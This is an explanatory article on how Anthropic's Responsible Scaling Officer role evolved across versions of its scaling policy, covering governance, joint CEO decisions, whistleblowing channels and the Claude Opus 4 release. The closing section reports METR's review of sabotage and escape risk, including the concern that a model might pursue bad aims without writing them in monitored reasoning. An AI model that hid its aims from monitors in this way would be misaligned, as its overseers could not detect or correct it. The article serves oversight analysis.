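# How Anthropic redefined its Responsible Scaling Officer, from version 2.0 of its scaling policy onward

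## The policy, its overseers and the officer's role in 2023

The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is the Anthropic employee responsible for carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary written policy for managing catastrophic risks from its Claude AI models. When Anthropic first published the policy in September 2023, the officer's job was to monitor and report. The company rewrote the policy as version 2.0 in October 2024. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that under this version the officer and the chief executive (CEO) decide together whether a model is safely short of having a dangerous ability and settle questions about its release. A second rewrite, version 3.0, followed in February 2026. Under the July 2026 revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the officer and the CEO approve a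 Risk Report every three to six months and consider it when deciding on training and release, but the company no longer promises to put particular safeguards in place regardless of what other developers do.

### An if-then rule

The core of the original policy was a promise that if a model reached a given dangerous ability, Anthropic would have specified safeguards in place, and would delay training or release until it did. In autumn 2023, Anthropic's CEO described an "if-then structure" in *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit*. Anthropic credited ARC Evals, a group that tested AI models for dangerous abilities, with originating the general scheme.

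Version 1.0, which Anthropic (2023) put into effect on September 19, 2023, covers only catastrophes, meaning harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars that a model directly causes. A model can do such harm when people use it, or merely by existing, since someone might steal it or it might escape during internal use. Anthropic set conditions on release to address the first danger and on training to address the second, so the policy could in principle halt work on a model that would never be released.

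The company sorted abilities and safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 was for systems with no catastrophic potential, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for models of the time, including Claude 2, which showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but were too unreliable to add much to what a search engine offers. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks that test for early signs that it could copy itself and survive unaided.

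ASL-3 models required two sets of safeguards. Before training one, Anthropic would need security good enough that hackers without state backing were unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic could release the model only after world-class experts had tried and failed to get seriously useful help causing a catastrophe from it. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model.

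In a footnote Anthropic also ruled out one excuse. It measured a model's danger against a world without other advanced AI, so a rival's dangerous model would not make an equally dangerous Claude acceptable. (Since 2026 the company has allowed itself comparisons of this kind, under conditions.)

The policy works only if tests give warning before a model becomes dangerous, and models grow in jumps, so Anthropic built in a margin. It measured a model's scale in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computation. Staff would test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and new tools. They would set the tests to give warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the real threshold. If a model crossed the warning level just after a clean test, the next test would come at no more than four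 times that effective compute. That would leave a factor of about 1.5 before the real threshold and let training continue while staff finished testing.

If a test was triggered and the security measures for the next level already existed, Anthropic would put them in place and continue training. Otherwise, it would pause and check whether the test had been too sensitive. It would then write better tests if the alarm was false, or wait for the safeguards if it was real. If the model turned out to have passed the next level already, staff would lock down the weights immediately, and senior people would consider deleting them. If a model already on sale proved more capable than the tests had shown, Anthropic would stop supplying it to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks.

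### The Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's board of directors (the Board) and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) oversee the policy and the officer. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must legally balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and a stated mission. The company relies on the LTBT, whose trustees choose most of the directors, to hold them to that obligation. According to Anthropic, the trustees own no equity, take no share of profits and are paid only for their time. They pick their own successors in consultation with the company. Recent appointees include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and the Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs, who joined in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

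The trust's power comes from a special class of stock for electing and removing directors. In 2023 that power was still growing. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the trustees as electing "a gradually increasing number" of directors. By November 2026 the trust could appoint and remove four of the seven directors, Stokel-Walker reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) when the company listed its shares. The founders effectively choose the other three, because a company they jointly own holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

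The trust's four of seven board seats form a majority only when all four are filled. In early October 2026, before the listing, one of them was empty, as loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the CEO could break a tie.

Choosing directors is also very different from deciding about a particular model. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, had seen no explicit mandate for the company to defer to the Board on questions such as whether to release a dangerous model. The prospectus does not settle who has the final say, so one has to look at the RSP for that.

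### Who did what under version 1.0

Amodei told the summit that the RSP was "a formal directive" of the Board, and that an officer was already in place to ensure compliance and report to the LTBT. The policy itself contains little more about the officer. It describes the role in three sentences, which make up the seventh of eight "procedural commitments". The table lists everything Anthropic assigned to a named person or body for running the policy.

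| | Duties | Information received | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSO | See that the commitments are "executed properly"; report every quarter to the Board and LTBT on implementation, noting any deficiencies; report sooner on substantial failures | None specified | None |
| Board | Consider each proposed change to the RSP | Evaluation results, promptly; the officer's reports | Whether to approve the change |
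| LTBT | Advise before the Board approves a change | Evaluation results, promptly; the officer's reports | None |
| CEO and chief information security officer | Meet at once if a model has already passed the next ASL during training | None specified | Whether the danger merits deleting the weights |

Anthropic's directors controlled testing by approving changes to the RSP. The company treated changes to the set of evaluations as ordinary updates to the policy, and the Board had to approve any update, after consultation with the LTBT, before anyone implemented it. Anthropic had no separate procedure for directors to approve an evaluation before staff ran it.

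This gave the Board more control over training than the table suggests. Staff who concluded that an alarm was false had to write new evaluations and take them through the update process before the run could resume. If the alarm was real, training had to wait for the next level's safeguards and for a definition of the level after that, which also required an update. In both cases the Board had to approve an update before training continued, unless those safeguards and definitions were ready in advance. This requirement was the closest version 1.0 came to giving a named body a veto over a model, and it was a side effect of the rules for amending the policy.

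The RSO had nothing comparable. An officer who became convinced in mid-quarter that a training run should stop could write to the Board and the trustees, but version 1.0 provided for no further step. Anthropic also promised a "safety review of new training runs and deployments" without saying who would conduct it or who could refuse a release. The procedure for a tripped test was written almost entirely in terms of what "we" will do, and it named nobody to declare the alarm, judge whether it was false or order the pause. The emergency meeting about deleting weights was to bring together "stakeholders including" the two executives in the table, so the RSO could be invited but was not guaranteed a place.

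There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. If a company decides in advance which test result stops a training run, nobody needs the authority to stop it, and nobody can be pressured not to. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) argues similarly that thresholds set beforehand help keep production pressure from relaxing standards, though they may turn out crude or arbitrary. On that view, the remaining job is to check that people follow the rule and to tell the directors when they don't, which is roughly the job the RSO had. The case is weaker because the policy still required a good deal of judgment. Someone had to decide whether a test was "overly conservative", whether staff had tried hard enough to bring out what a model could do, and what unclear passages meant. Version 1.0 did not assign the last of these tasks to anyone.

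The officer's reporting line to the Board and the trustees still had some value, because the reports did not go through the CEO and Anthropic wanted deficiencies spelled out. It is less clear how independent those reports would be, since the policy did not bar the officer from holding another senior post. The first RSO, Sam McCandlish, was a co-founder and the chief technology officer. He held the role until October 2024, when another co-founder, Jared Kaplan, took over, according to Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024).

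### The first year

In May 2024, eight months into the policy, Anthropic conceded that it was ambiguous in places. The company also reported that the Board and the LTBT were getting regular updates, that all employees were getting evaluation reports and quarterly news of progress on safeguards, and that an internal "stress-testing" team had begun to look for holes in its evaluations. The officer had a new function as well, because employees could already report noncompliance anonymously to the RSO. Version 1.0 had called for such a process only by the time the company reached ASL-3, and had not said who would receive the reports.

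In October 2024 Anthropic published the results of its first review of its own compliance. On its policy updates page, Anthropic (2026) lists four places where it "fell short of meeting the full letter" of version 1.0.

In the best-known lapse, which was also the smallest, staff finished the latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval had ended. Anthropic defended the delay by saying that staff had used the time to get better at drawing out the model's abilities, which improved the tests. To address the problem, it clarified how to count the interval and lengthened it to six months. Doubling the interval is a large response to a three-day overrun, but the stated reason, that rushing makes tests worse, is plausible.

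The second shortfall concerned who had to approve changes to the autonomy tests. Version 1.0 included five sample tasks, among them building a simple computer worm and planting a backdoor in another language model. Anthropic labelled them placeholders that would almost certainly change, and staff replaced them without amending the RSP. The company acknowledged that the policy "could be interpreted" as requiring an amendment, in which case the Board should have approved the new tasks, after consulting the LTBT, before anyone relied on them. If no amendment was required, the staff had done nothing wrong. Anthropic considered the new tasks a stronger test, and they may well have been, but the staff who changed the tests were in effect also deciding whether they needed approval.

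Third, some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, such as letting it reason step by step in writing or sampling several answers and keeping the best one. Tests without these techniques can make a model look less dangerous than it is, and version 1.0 called for the best methods the company knew of. Anthropic rated the risk of a serious underestimate as "low", said that its internal report had disclosed the gaps, and began tracking them. By May, the stress-testing team had already written up possible underestimates in the evaluations of Claude 3 Opus, and the Board had seen its comments.

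The fourth item probably matters most for the design, though it got the least attention. In one domain, which Anthropic did not name, staff had not designed the evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer. The company explained that its methods could not yet make such predictions confidently, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. Without the buffer, the calculation that lets training continue safely between tests no longer holds. Anthropic considered the risk minimal at the time because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but acknowledged that it might need numerical predictions later.

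Anthropic judged that all four "posed minimal risk" to the safety of its models. It added in the announcement that the tests still showed the models to be far enough from the thresholds. Anthropic was assessing its own work, and it relied partly on the evaluations whose quality was in question. Still, nothing in the list suggests that the tests missed a dangerous model, and Anthropic disclosed the list voluntarily. It did not say whether the officer's quarterly reports had identified any of the four before the review did.

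Anthropic concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed a better process for tracking compliance. A more flexible policy leaves more to judgment, so it matters more who makes the decisions, which version 1.0 had mostly left unspecified. Tracking compliance, by contrast, had been the RSO's job from the start. Along with the new policy, the company advertised for a Head of Responsible Scaling, a post separate from the RSO's, to coordinate the many teams whose work the RSP now depended on.

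## October 2024: version 2.0 and joint decisions with the chief executive

Version 2.0 took effect on October 15, 2024, and gave most of this judgment to two people, the CEO and the RSO. Anthropic stopped using ASL as a label for models and used it only for sets of safeguards, called ASL Standards. All its models at the time had to meet the ASL-2 Standard. A model that reached a Capability Threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the company set in advance, had to meet a higher standard, called its Required Safeguards. Anthropic began with two thresholds. One was the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other was the ability either to do the whole job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or to speed up AI progress dramatically.

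The company kept its promise not to train or release models without adequate safeguards, but it changed how it would judge whether a model needed more of them. Version 1.0 relied on test scores, whereas version 2.0 requires staff to argue, from all the evidence they have, that a model is far enough below each threshold. If they can't make the case, the company treats the model as though it had crossed the threshold, so a model can fail simply because nobody can rule the danger out.

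Anthropic explained in the policy's changelog that predefined tests could miss new risks or trigger too early, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the Board to approve them in advance. As a result, the directors lost the control over paused training runs that they had gained by accident. An argument, unlike a test score, needs someone to judge it, so Anthropic also had to specify who would do so.

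### The seven duties

Under version 1.0, the RSO made sure that others carried out the commitments properly. In version 2.0, Anthropic made the RSO "responsible for reducing catastrophic risk", mainly by ensuring that the policy was both designed and implemented well. It listed seven duties and noted that the list was not exhaustive. The table shows each duty beside the closest passage in version 1.0.

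| Duty of the RSO in version 2.0 | Nearest equivalent in version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| 1. Propose updates to the policy to the Board, as needed | The Board approves updates; no named proposer |
| 2. Approve relevant training or deployment decisions, based on capability and safeguard assessments | A safety review of new training runs and deployments; no named reviewer |
| 3. Review major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy | A check of distribution partners' contracts; no named checker |
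| 4. Oversee implementation, including the allocation of sufficient resources | The RSO ensures proper execution; no mention of resources |
| 5. Receive and address reports of possible noncompliance | A reporting process, due by ASL-3; no named recipient |
| 6. Promptly notify the Board of noncompliance that poses material risk | The RSO tells the Board and the LTBT of substantial failures |
| 7. Make judgment calls on interpreting and applying the policy | None |

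Much of this work already existed, but the RSO was now responsible for it. The second duty is the main increase in the officer's power. The first adds a little less than it seems to, because elsewhere in the same document Anthropic has the CEO and the RSO propose changes together. It is therefore unclear whether an officer could take an amendment to the Board over the CEO's objection.

Under the sixth duty, the RSO no longer has to report lapses to the trustees, though nothing forbids it. Version 1.0 required reports to both the trustees and the directors, but version 2.0 mentions only the Board, and a footnote allows lapses that add minimal risk to wait for a quarterly summary.

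### From report to release

The path to a decision about a model's abilities has five steps:

1. Staff routinely check whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one that went through full testing. It is if its Effective Compute has grown at least fourfold, or if six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements have accumulated.
2. If so, they carry out a comprehensive assessment. They map the ways in which someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, test for the necessary skills, and try to draw those skills out with the resources a realistic attacker would have. They also forecast how much the results might improve before the next round.
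3. They write a Capability Report, which argues that the threshold is far enough away and recommends what to do about deployment.
4. The report goes to the CEO and the RSO, who make the "ultimate determination" of whether the argument succeeds and decide "any deployment-related issues". Ideally this happens within about a month of the model's becoming notably more capable.
5. If the two decide to deploy, they share the decision, the report and any feedback with the Board and the LTBT "before moving forward".

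When the argument fails, the model needs the ASL-3 Standard. Staff then write a Safeguards Report for each Required Safeguard, arguing that the protections are in place and work. The same two people decide whether this is true. Staff must also confirm that the model doesn't need ASL-4. If the safeguards fall short, Anthropic promises to restrict deployment and further scaling.

Neither the directors nor the trustees approve anything in either procedure. According to Anthropic's glossary, the Board "approves the RSP and receives Capability Reports and Safeguards Reports", while the LTBT advises on policy changes and also receives the reports. The notice must come before the release, but the policy sets no minimum interval, so an email an hour ahead would satisfy it. The directors could still use whatever general authority they have over the CEO, but they would be acting outside the RSP.

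The duty to inform them is also incomplete. After a Capability Report, it applies only to a decision to deploy, so the CEO and RSO could clear a model for continued training inside the company without telling either body. After a Safeguards Report, it covers both deployment and training. In that case, the original text had the CEO and RSO send the Board the Capability Report, apparently because of a copying error. Anthropic had corrected this to the Safeguards Report by version 2.2 in May 2025.

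The Board still had one indirect check on the most dangerous models. Before deploying a model that had passed an ASL-3 threshold, staff had to test it against the ASL-4 thresholds, which Anthropic had not yet defined. Adding them meant amending the policy, which required the Board's approval. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the next level in advance and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

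Anthropic asks internal teams and outside experts for feedback on every report, but generally to improve its methods for next time. For "high-stakes issues" only, the CEO and RSO will "likely" seek feedback before they decide. A colleague may therefore find a flaw in a routine Capability Report only after the release.

### Who can stop a run or a release

The RSO can do two things alone. One is to order a comprehensive assessment when neither trigger in the first step has been met. This is useful when something unexpected happens, such as a new technique making a model much more capable in a few weeks. But Anthropic did not say whether a planned release has to wait for the result.

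The other appears in footnote 9. If an assessment shows a model "just barely below" a threshold, the RSO may limit further training to less than the default fourfold increase in Effective Compute until the ASL-3 measures are in place. This is the only place in version 2.0 where one named person can restrain training without anyone else's agreement, though the power is narrow and the footnote does not mention release.

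The CEO and RSO can jointly approve interim measures when a model needs ASL-3 safeguards that aren't ready. These measures must provide "the same level of assurance" as the ASL-3 standard but be quicker or simpler to put in place. Anthropic's examples include blocking some of the model's answers, switching to a weaker model for a dangerous subject, and moving the weights to an isolated network. The CEO and RSO must share their plan with the Board and the LTBT, though in this case they don't have to do so beforehand. The policy sets no deadline for replacing the interim measures with the full standard.

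Version 2.0 assigns the drastic steps to "we", the company as a whole, and names nobody to order them. If interim measures can't reduce the risk enough, Anthropic will withdraw the model from use and substitute one below the threshold, or delete the weights if the problem is security. If another model in training becomes as capable as the one that needs ASL-3 security, Anthropic will pause training until that security is in place. Version 1.0 had required an emergency meeting about deleting weights, but version 2.0 does not.

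The company must withdraw the model if it lacks adequate interim measures, even though the policy doesn't name who makes that decision. Some other decision therefore has to trigger the duty, and the RSO may have more influence here than is apparent from the text. The RSO and the chief executive must both approve interim measures. If the RSO refuses because the measures are too weak, and that refusal counts, the company has no adequate interim measures and must withdraw the model. It is hard to determine whether the refusal would count.

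### If the two disagree

Suppose staff finish testing a model with an Effective Compute of 100 units, and their best guess is that a model of about 250 units would cross the weapons threshold. By default, training could continue to 400 units before the next comprehensive assessment was due. The RSO can use footnote 9, without the CEO's agreement, to cap the increase at twofold, which would stop training at 200 units, before the estimated threshold.

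Even this is less reliable than the arithmetic suggests, because an RSO who sets a cap has to make the kind of estimate that Anthropic had given up on when it dropped the sixfold buffer. If the true threshold were 180 units, the twofold cap would exceed it.

Suppose the CEO now wants to release the 100-unit model under ASL-2, and the RSO objects. The cap doesn't apply, because it governs only further training. The outcome depends on why the RSO objects. If the RSO thinks the Capability Report has not shown that the model is safely below the threshold, the policy treats the threshold as crossed, because both people must find that the argument succeeds. The model would then need ASL-3 safeguards, or interim measures of equal strength, before release. If the RSO accepts the report but wants another month to improve the monitoring of misuse, that looks like a "deployment-related issue", for which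 the policy has no default.

On one reading, joint approval gives the CEO and the RSO each a veto. Anthropic lists "approving" training and deployment decisions among the RSO's duties, and approval would be a formality if the RSO could not withhold it. The last step before release also begins "If the CEO and RSO decide to proceed", a condition that is not met if only one of them decides to.

The alternative is that the RSO, as an employee, must eventually yield. The policy describes the officer as "a designated member of staff", and staff ordinarily answer to the chief executive. It contains no rules on what happens if the two disagree, who appoints the RSO and for how long, or who may remove one and on what grounds. A CEO who could not get the RSO's approval might therefore appoint a different RSO without clearly breaking any provision of version 2.0.

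Footnote 17 does not settle what happens when the RSO and the CEO disagree. Where the policy is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic will follow the "Responsible Scaling Officer or CEO's judgment" and try to clarify the text in the next update. If the missing tie-break is such an ambiguity, the RSO and the CEO have equal authority to resolve it, each in their own favor. The "or" also weakens the seventh duty, because the RSO shares the power to interpret the policy with the CEO.

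The wording is better read as giving the RSO a veto, but the RSO's position as an employee is probably a better guide to what would happen if a determined CEO pushed. An override would still carry risk for the CEO, because the RSO could treat it as noncompliance and notify the Board, whose directors would see that one person had made a decision meant to be joint. Anthropic's drafters may also have simply expected the two to talk until they agreed. The company did not clarify this in its next two revisions. In version 2.2, it kept the wording of the seven duties and the joint determination, as well as the "or" in the footnote.

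### Kaplan succeeds McCandlish

When Anthropic redefined the role, Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, replaced Sam McCandlish as Responsible Scaling Officer. McCandlish kept his other post. The company did not explain in its announcement how it chose Kaplan.

As chief science officer, Kaplan was well equipped to judge the quality of a Capability Report, and as a co-founder he was probably harder to push aside than a compliance manager would have been. But he was also one of the people with the most reason to want the company's models trained and sold. Both people making the decision were senior insiders, so the RSO's approval added a second opinion but little independence.

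He also had another full-time job, which may be why Anthropic wanted a Head of Responsible Scaling. The teams that needed coordinating had different tasks. For example, the Frontier Red Team assessed what models could do, Trust & Safety built protections for their release, and a separate RSP team drafted the policy and checked how it was carried out. The text of version 2.0 gives the Head no role, so whoever took the post could do much of the RSP's daily work without having any say in the final determination.

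### Reactions to the new terms

Zach Stein-Perlman, who compares AI companies' safety commitments, addressed this point in a forum post, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* (2024). He thought it reasonable for Anthropic to replace its list of ASL-3 deployment safeguards with a general requirement to show that the safeguards work, since the right ones are hard to know in advance. But he thought this made the procedural checks "super important", and wrote that the procedure "isn't much more than CEO and RSO decide". He would have preferred strong auditing by outsiders.

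He also applied the LeCun test, named after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who is sceptical of catastrophic risk. A policy passes if it would still be enough when adopted by a company that did not share Anthropic's worries. Stein-Perlman concluded that Anthropic's policy would not pass. The joint determination illustrates why, because two executives who both think the danger is overblown could follow every step and approve everything.

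About once a year, Anthropic would commission a third party to review whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. The review would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In the dispute over the 100-unit model, the reviewer could check whether the RSO had approved the release, but judging whether the approval was sensible would be outside the scope of the review.

Stein-Perlman had called the new ASL-3 security standard too vague. In the discussion under the post, another commenter pointed out that it was more specific than the old one about which attackers it covered and how staff should validate the defences. Stein-Perlman then agreed that committing the company to particular measures would waste effort while nobody knew which ones would matter most, but he still held that a strong version of this flexible approach required external auditing. The campaign group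 SaferAI was harsher, calling the whole policy weaker and vaguer than its predecessor. One commenter in the thread agreed that the policy was vaguer but thought only parts of it were weaker. The commenter judged the threshold for AI research to be much higher, for instance, but the security standard to be no weaker.

An Anthropic employee who had worked on the update and belonged to the company's internal stress-testing team answered some of the criticisms. Stein-Perlman objected that staff would check only "routinely" whether six months had passed. If they checked at five and a half months and again at seven and a half, the full assessment would be late. The employee thought the policy already amounted to an assessment at least every six months. Stein-Perlman accepted that this was the intention and invited him to say so outright. The RSO could order an assessment at any time, which would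 prevent the delay if the officer noticed the problem.

The thread also shows how much the seventh duty might matter. Stein-Perlman had earlier accused Anthropic of misdescribing its own 2023 threshold for autonomy. He took the threshold to be success on half of five listed tasks, which Anthropic had treated as only an early warning. A commenter reread the text and concluded that the threshold was success on half of a broader class of tasks, from which the five were a sample. Stein-Perlman withdrew the charge. The commenter still considered five tasks a poor warning, and the arithmetic supports this view, since a model that could do exactly half of such tasks would have an even chance of passing two or fewer of the five. Careful readers had needed a long argument to work out what the threshold was, but under version 2.0 either the RSO or the CEO could rule on such a question quickly.

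Stein-Perlman's remaining concern was the clause on loosening the policy. Anthropic had originally expected to loosen it only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to version 2.0's amendment rule that it might lower the Required Safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. In that case, Anthropic's own contribution to the danger would be small, and it would acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. Stein-Perlman accepted the idea but wanted a blunter admission, such as an estimate of how many deaths a year the company expected its own models to cause.

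## Noncompliance reports and the role in use, 2024 to early 2026

In version 2.0, Anthropic also gave the RSO, one of the two people who approve models, the job of handling reports that the company had broken its own policy. Staff could already send such reports anonymously, but the company now set out what should happen to them.

### From a report to the Board

Anthropic promises to track and investigate every report, as well as possible breaches it learns of in other ways. If an investigation confirms a breach, the company must take "appropriate and proportional corrective action" and document it. The RSO tells the Board promptly if the risk is material, or in a quarterly summary if it is minimal. The RSO also updates the Board regularly on substantial cases and overall trends.

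Anthropic did not name an investigator or set a deadline. Since the RSO's duties include "receiving and addressing" reports, the officer presumably investigates them or chooses someone else to do it. The RSO also seems to judge whether a breach is material, which determines whether the directors hear of it at once or up to three months later.

Anthropic promised separate channels for employees who think a model is too dangerous even though everyone has followed the procedure. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public.

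Anthropic had a written policy on noncompliance reports and retaliation by 2024, but did not publish it until December 2025, fourteen months after version 2.0. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's first assessment, *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), people report through NAVEX, an outside company's tool, and the reports go to the RSO. Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and directors, though it seems to cover research partners and outside testers too. It applies only to breaches of the RSP; lawbreaking and other misconduct fall under other policies, which Anthropic had not published.

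An Anthropic employee explained in 2024 that a reporter can attach documents and gets a random password, which they can use to log in later and exchange messages anonymously. The site is open to the public, so people can use it from a personal device or after leaving the company. Anonymity doesn't help much when only one person could have known the facts, and that person has to rely on the promise of no retaliation. Anthropic considers these internal reports legally protected, but AIWI still wanted to establish the legal basis for that. The legal basis matters because an employee can enforce a legal right in court, whereas enforcing a company's promise is largely up to the company.

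As a reason for caution, AIWI cites the retaliation cases that the US Securities and Exchange Commission documented, in 95% of which the person had first reported internally. The figure is high partly because most people report internally first, and because an employer can't easily punish a report it doesn't know about. But it still suggests that a policy like Anthropic's needs strong protections against retaliation.

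### Complaints about the officer's own decisions

Noncompliance reports go to the RSO by default, so version 2.0 requires another route, to "one or more members of the Board of Directors", for reports about the RSO's own conduct. An engineer might need this route if they believed that the RSO had approved a model knowing that staff had left a worrying test result out of its Capability Report. According to AIWI, the policy that Anthropic published sends reports about the RSO to the company's president.

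The president, Daniela Amodei, is a director, so the arrangement fits the wording. It works well enough for a complaint about the RSO alone, such as ignoring an earlier report, but less well for a complaint about a release, because the RSO approves releases together with the CEO, who is the president's brother. Version 2.0 provides no separate route for complaints about the CEO, so by default they go to the RSO, who took part in the same decisions.

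In 2024, reports that bypassed the RSO already went to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. The Anthropic employee who described the tool conceded that people might find it uncomfortable to complain to her about her brother. He said he would email another director instead and would suggest adding that option. AIWI's summary of the policy published in December 2025 still mentions only the president.

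A more ordinary conflict arises when nobody accuses the RSO of anything. If an engineer finds that a test was faulty and reports it through the normal channel, the RSO learns that an earlier approval rested on bad evidence, and then helps decide how serious the mistake was and how soon to tell the directors. The separate route doesn't prevent this conflict, because the engineer has no reason to use it.

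Sending most reports to the RSO still makes sense, because the officer knows the policy well and can order a new assessment of a model, and because many breaches are probably as minor as the evaluations that finished three days late in 2024. Anthropic could have kept these advantages and removed much of the conflict by sending a copy of every report to a director chosen by the LTBT.

### Versions 2.1 and 2.2

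Anthropic revised the policy on March 31 and May 14, 2025, and neither revision changed the RSO's duties. Section 7.1, on internal governance, has seven items: the RSO, readiness for emergencies, sharing reports with staff, internal review, noncompliance, employee agreements and policy changes. All seven are worded the same in versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and only the footnote numbers differ. The change logs list no change to the role.

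In version 2.1, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons program, and split the two parts of the AI research threshold into separate thresholds. In version 2.2, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protection against theft by employees who can get access to systems that process a model's weights. The RSO therefore had to rule out more dangers, though the security standard was easier to confirm.

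Version 2.1 also corrected the copying error in the safeguards procedure, though the change log doesn't mention it.

Version 2.2 took effect at an awkward time, eight days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model released under the ASL-3 Standard. If Anthropic followed its amendment rule, the CEO and the RSO proposed a narrower standard and, at about the same time, judged whether the company met it. But the directors had to approve the change, so they had more say over it than over the release.

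Anthropic argued that the main weapons danger comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards, are more likely to cause this than theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. The argument is plausible, but a single employee who posted the weights online would also give many people an unguarded model.

Anthropic had to defend its procedure for amending the policy that year. Obsolete's newsletter article *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* criticized the company for dropping its 2023 promise to define warning tests for ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models. It asked what a commitment means if a company can go back on it without public scrutiny. A spokesperson denied that Anthropic could update the policy "at any time" and pointed to the roles of the CEO, the RSO, the Board and the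 LTBT. That explains who must agree to a change, but all of them belong to the company or its governance. Anthropic did record the dropped promise in the change log for version 2.1, explaining that thresholds don't naturally fall into discrete levels.

### The release of Claude Opus 4

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below the weapons threshold to need only ASL-2 protections, but it had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons. After releasing it, the company decided to give its next frontier model ASL-3 protections whether or not tests showed that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready in time and to start learning from their faults.

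Under version 2.2, the CEO and the RSO then had to settle several questions about Opus 4. The table shows how Anthropic answered them in the activation report.

| Question for the CEO and RSO | Published answer | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model safely below the weapons threshold? | Anthropic could not rule out the need for ASL-3 | Clearly better results than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including on tasks about acquiring viruses; some outside testers found it "qualitatively" different from earlier models |
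| Do the safeguards against misuse meet ASL-3? | Yes, though they would need improvement | Classifiers that block dangerous answers, monitoring, and rewards for finding jailbreaks; testers found a few potentially effective ones, and Anthropic identified fixes |
| Does the security meet ASL-3? | Yes, with more work to come | More than 100 new controls, including a second person's authorization for access to the weights |
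| Is the model far enough from needing ASL-4? | Yes | The conclusion only |

Some of these answers only narrowly met the standard. It anticipated that 5 to 10% of employees would work on security, and 5.2% did. Limits on how fast data can leave the company's secure systems, which should make large files such as a model's weights hard to steal, were still "preliminary". The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Someone had to judge that these measures were good enough, though none of this proves that the decision was wrong.

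Anthropic does not identify that person. Its activation report uses "we" throughout, and in the accompanying announcement Anthropic wrote that "we proactively decided" to launch Opus 4 under ASL-3. Neither document mentions the RSO or the CEO, or describes what the company told the Board and the LTBT. The two executives may well have made the determinations and informed both bodies before the release, as the policy required, but the documents don't show whether Kaplan pushed for the stronger standard, had doubts about it or simply agreed. He commented publicly on the model's risks, and RTTNews' *Anthropic implements advanced safety controls for powerful new AI model* (2025) identified him as the chief science officer.

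Once the RSO and the CEO accepted that nobody could show Opus 4 to be safely below the threshold, the policy did not allow them to release it under ASL-2. Anthropic still presented the decision to apply ASL-3 as a precaution, because it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold. Only the early preparation was voluntary, and without it Anthropic might have had to delay the release or rely on interim measures.

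Anthropic released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, at the same time under ASL-2. Sonnet 4 had also improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but Anthropic judged that it did not come close to the ASL-3 thresholds. The procedure thus assigned different standards to two models released together, which is some evidence that Anthropic applied the higher standard in response to test results as well as because it had planned to.

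Anthropic left open returning Opus 4 to ASL-2 if further testing showed it was safely below the threshold. The policy required the company to review and re-approve its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year. For Opus 4, that review would have been due by May 2026, but version 3.0 replaced the procedure in February.

### Later determinations and published breaches

In October 2025 METR, an outside group formerly called ARC Evals, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, might deliberately sabotage work or escape control. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists the material that Anthropic shared, including an unredacted draft review by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team and the internal evidence for ruling that Opus 4 had not passed the company's ASL-4 autonomy threshold.

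METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but thought Anthropic might be overconfident about the reliability of its monitoring, partly because Opus 4 might pursue simple bad aims without writing them down in its reasoning, where monitors could find them. METR's review was more substantive than the procedural review that version 2 required. But it came five months after the release, and METR was assessing Anthropic's report on sabotage, not how the RSO and the CEO had reached their decision.

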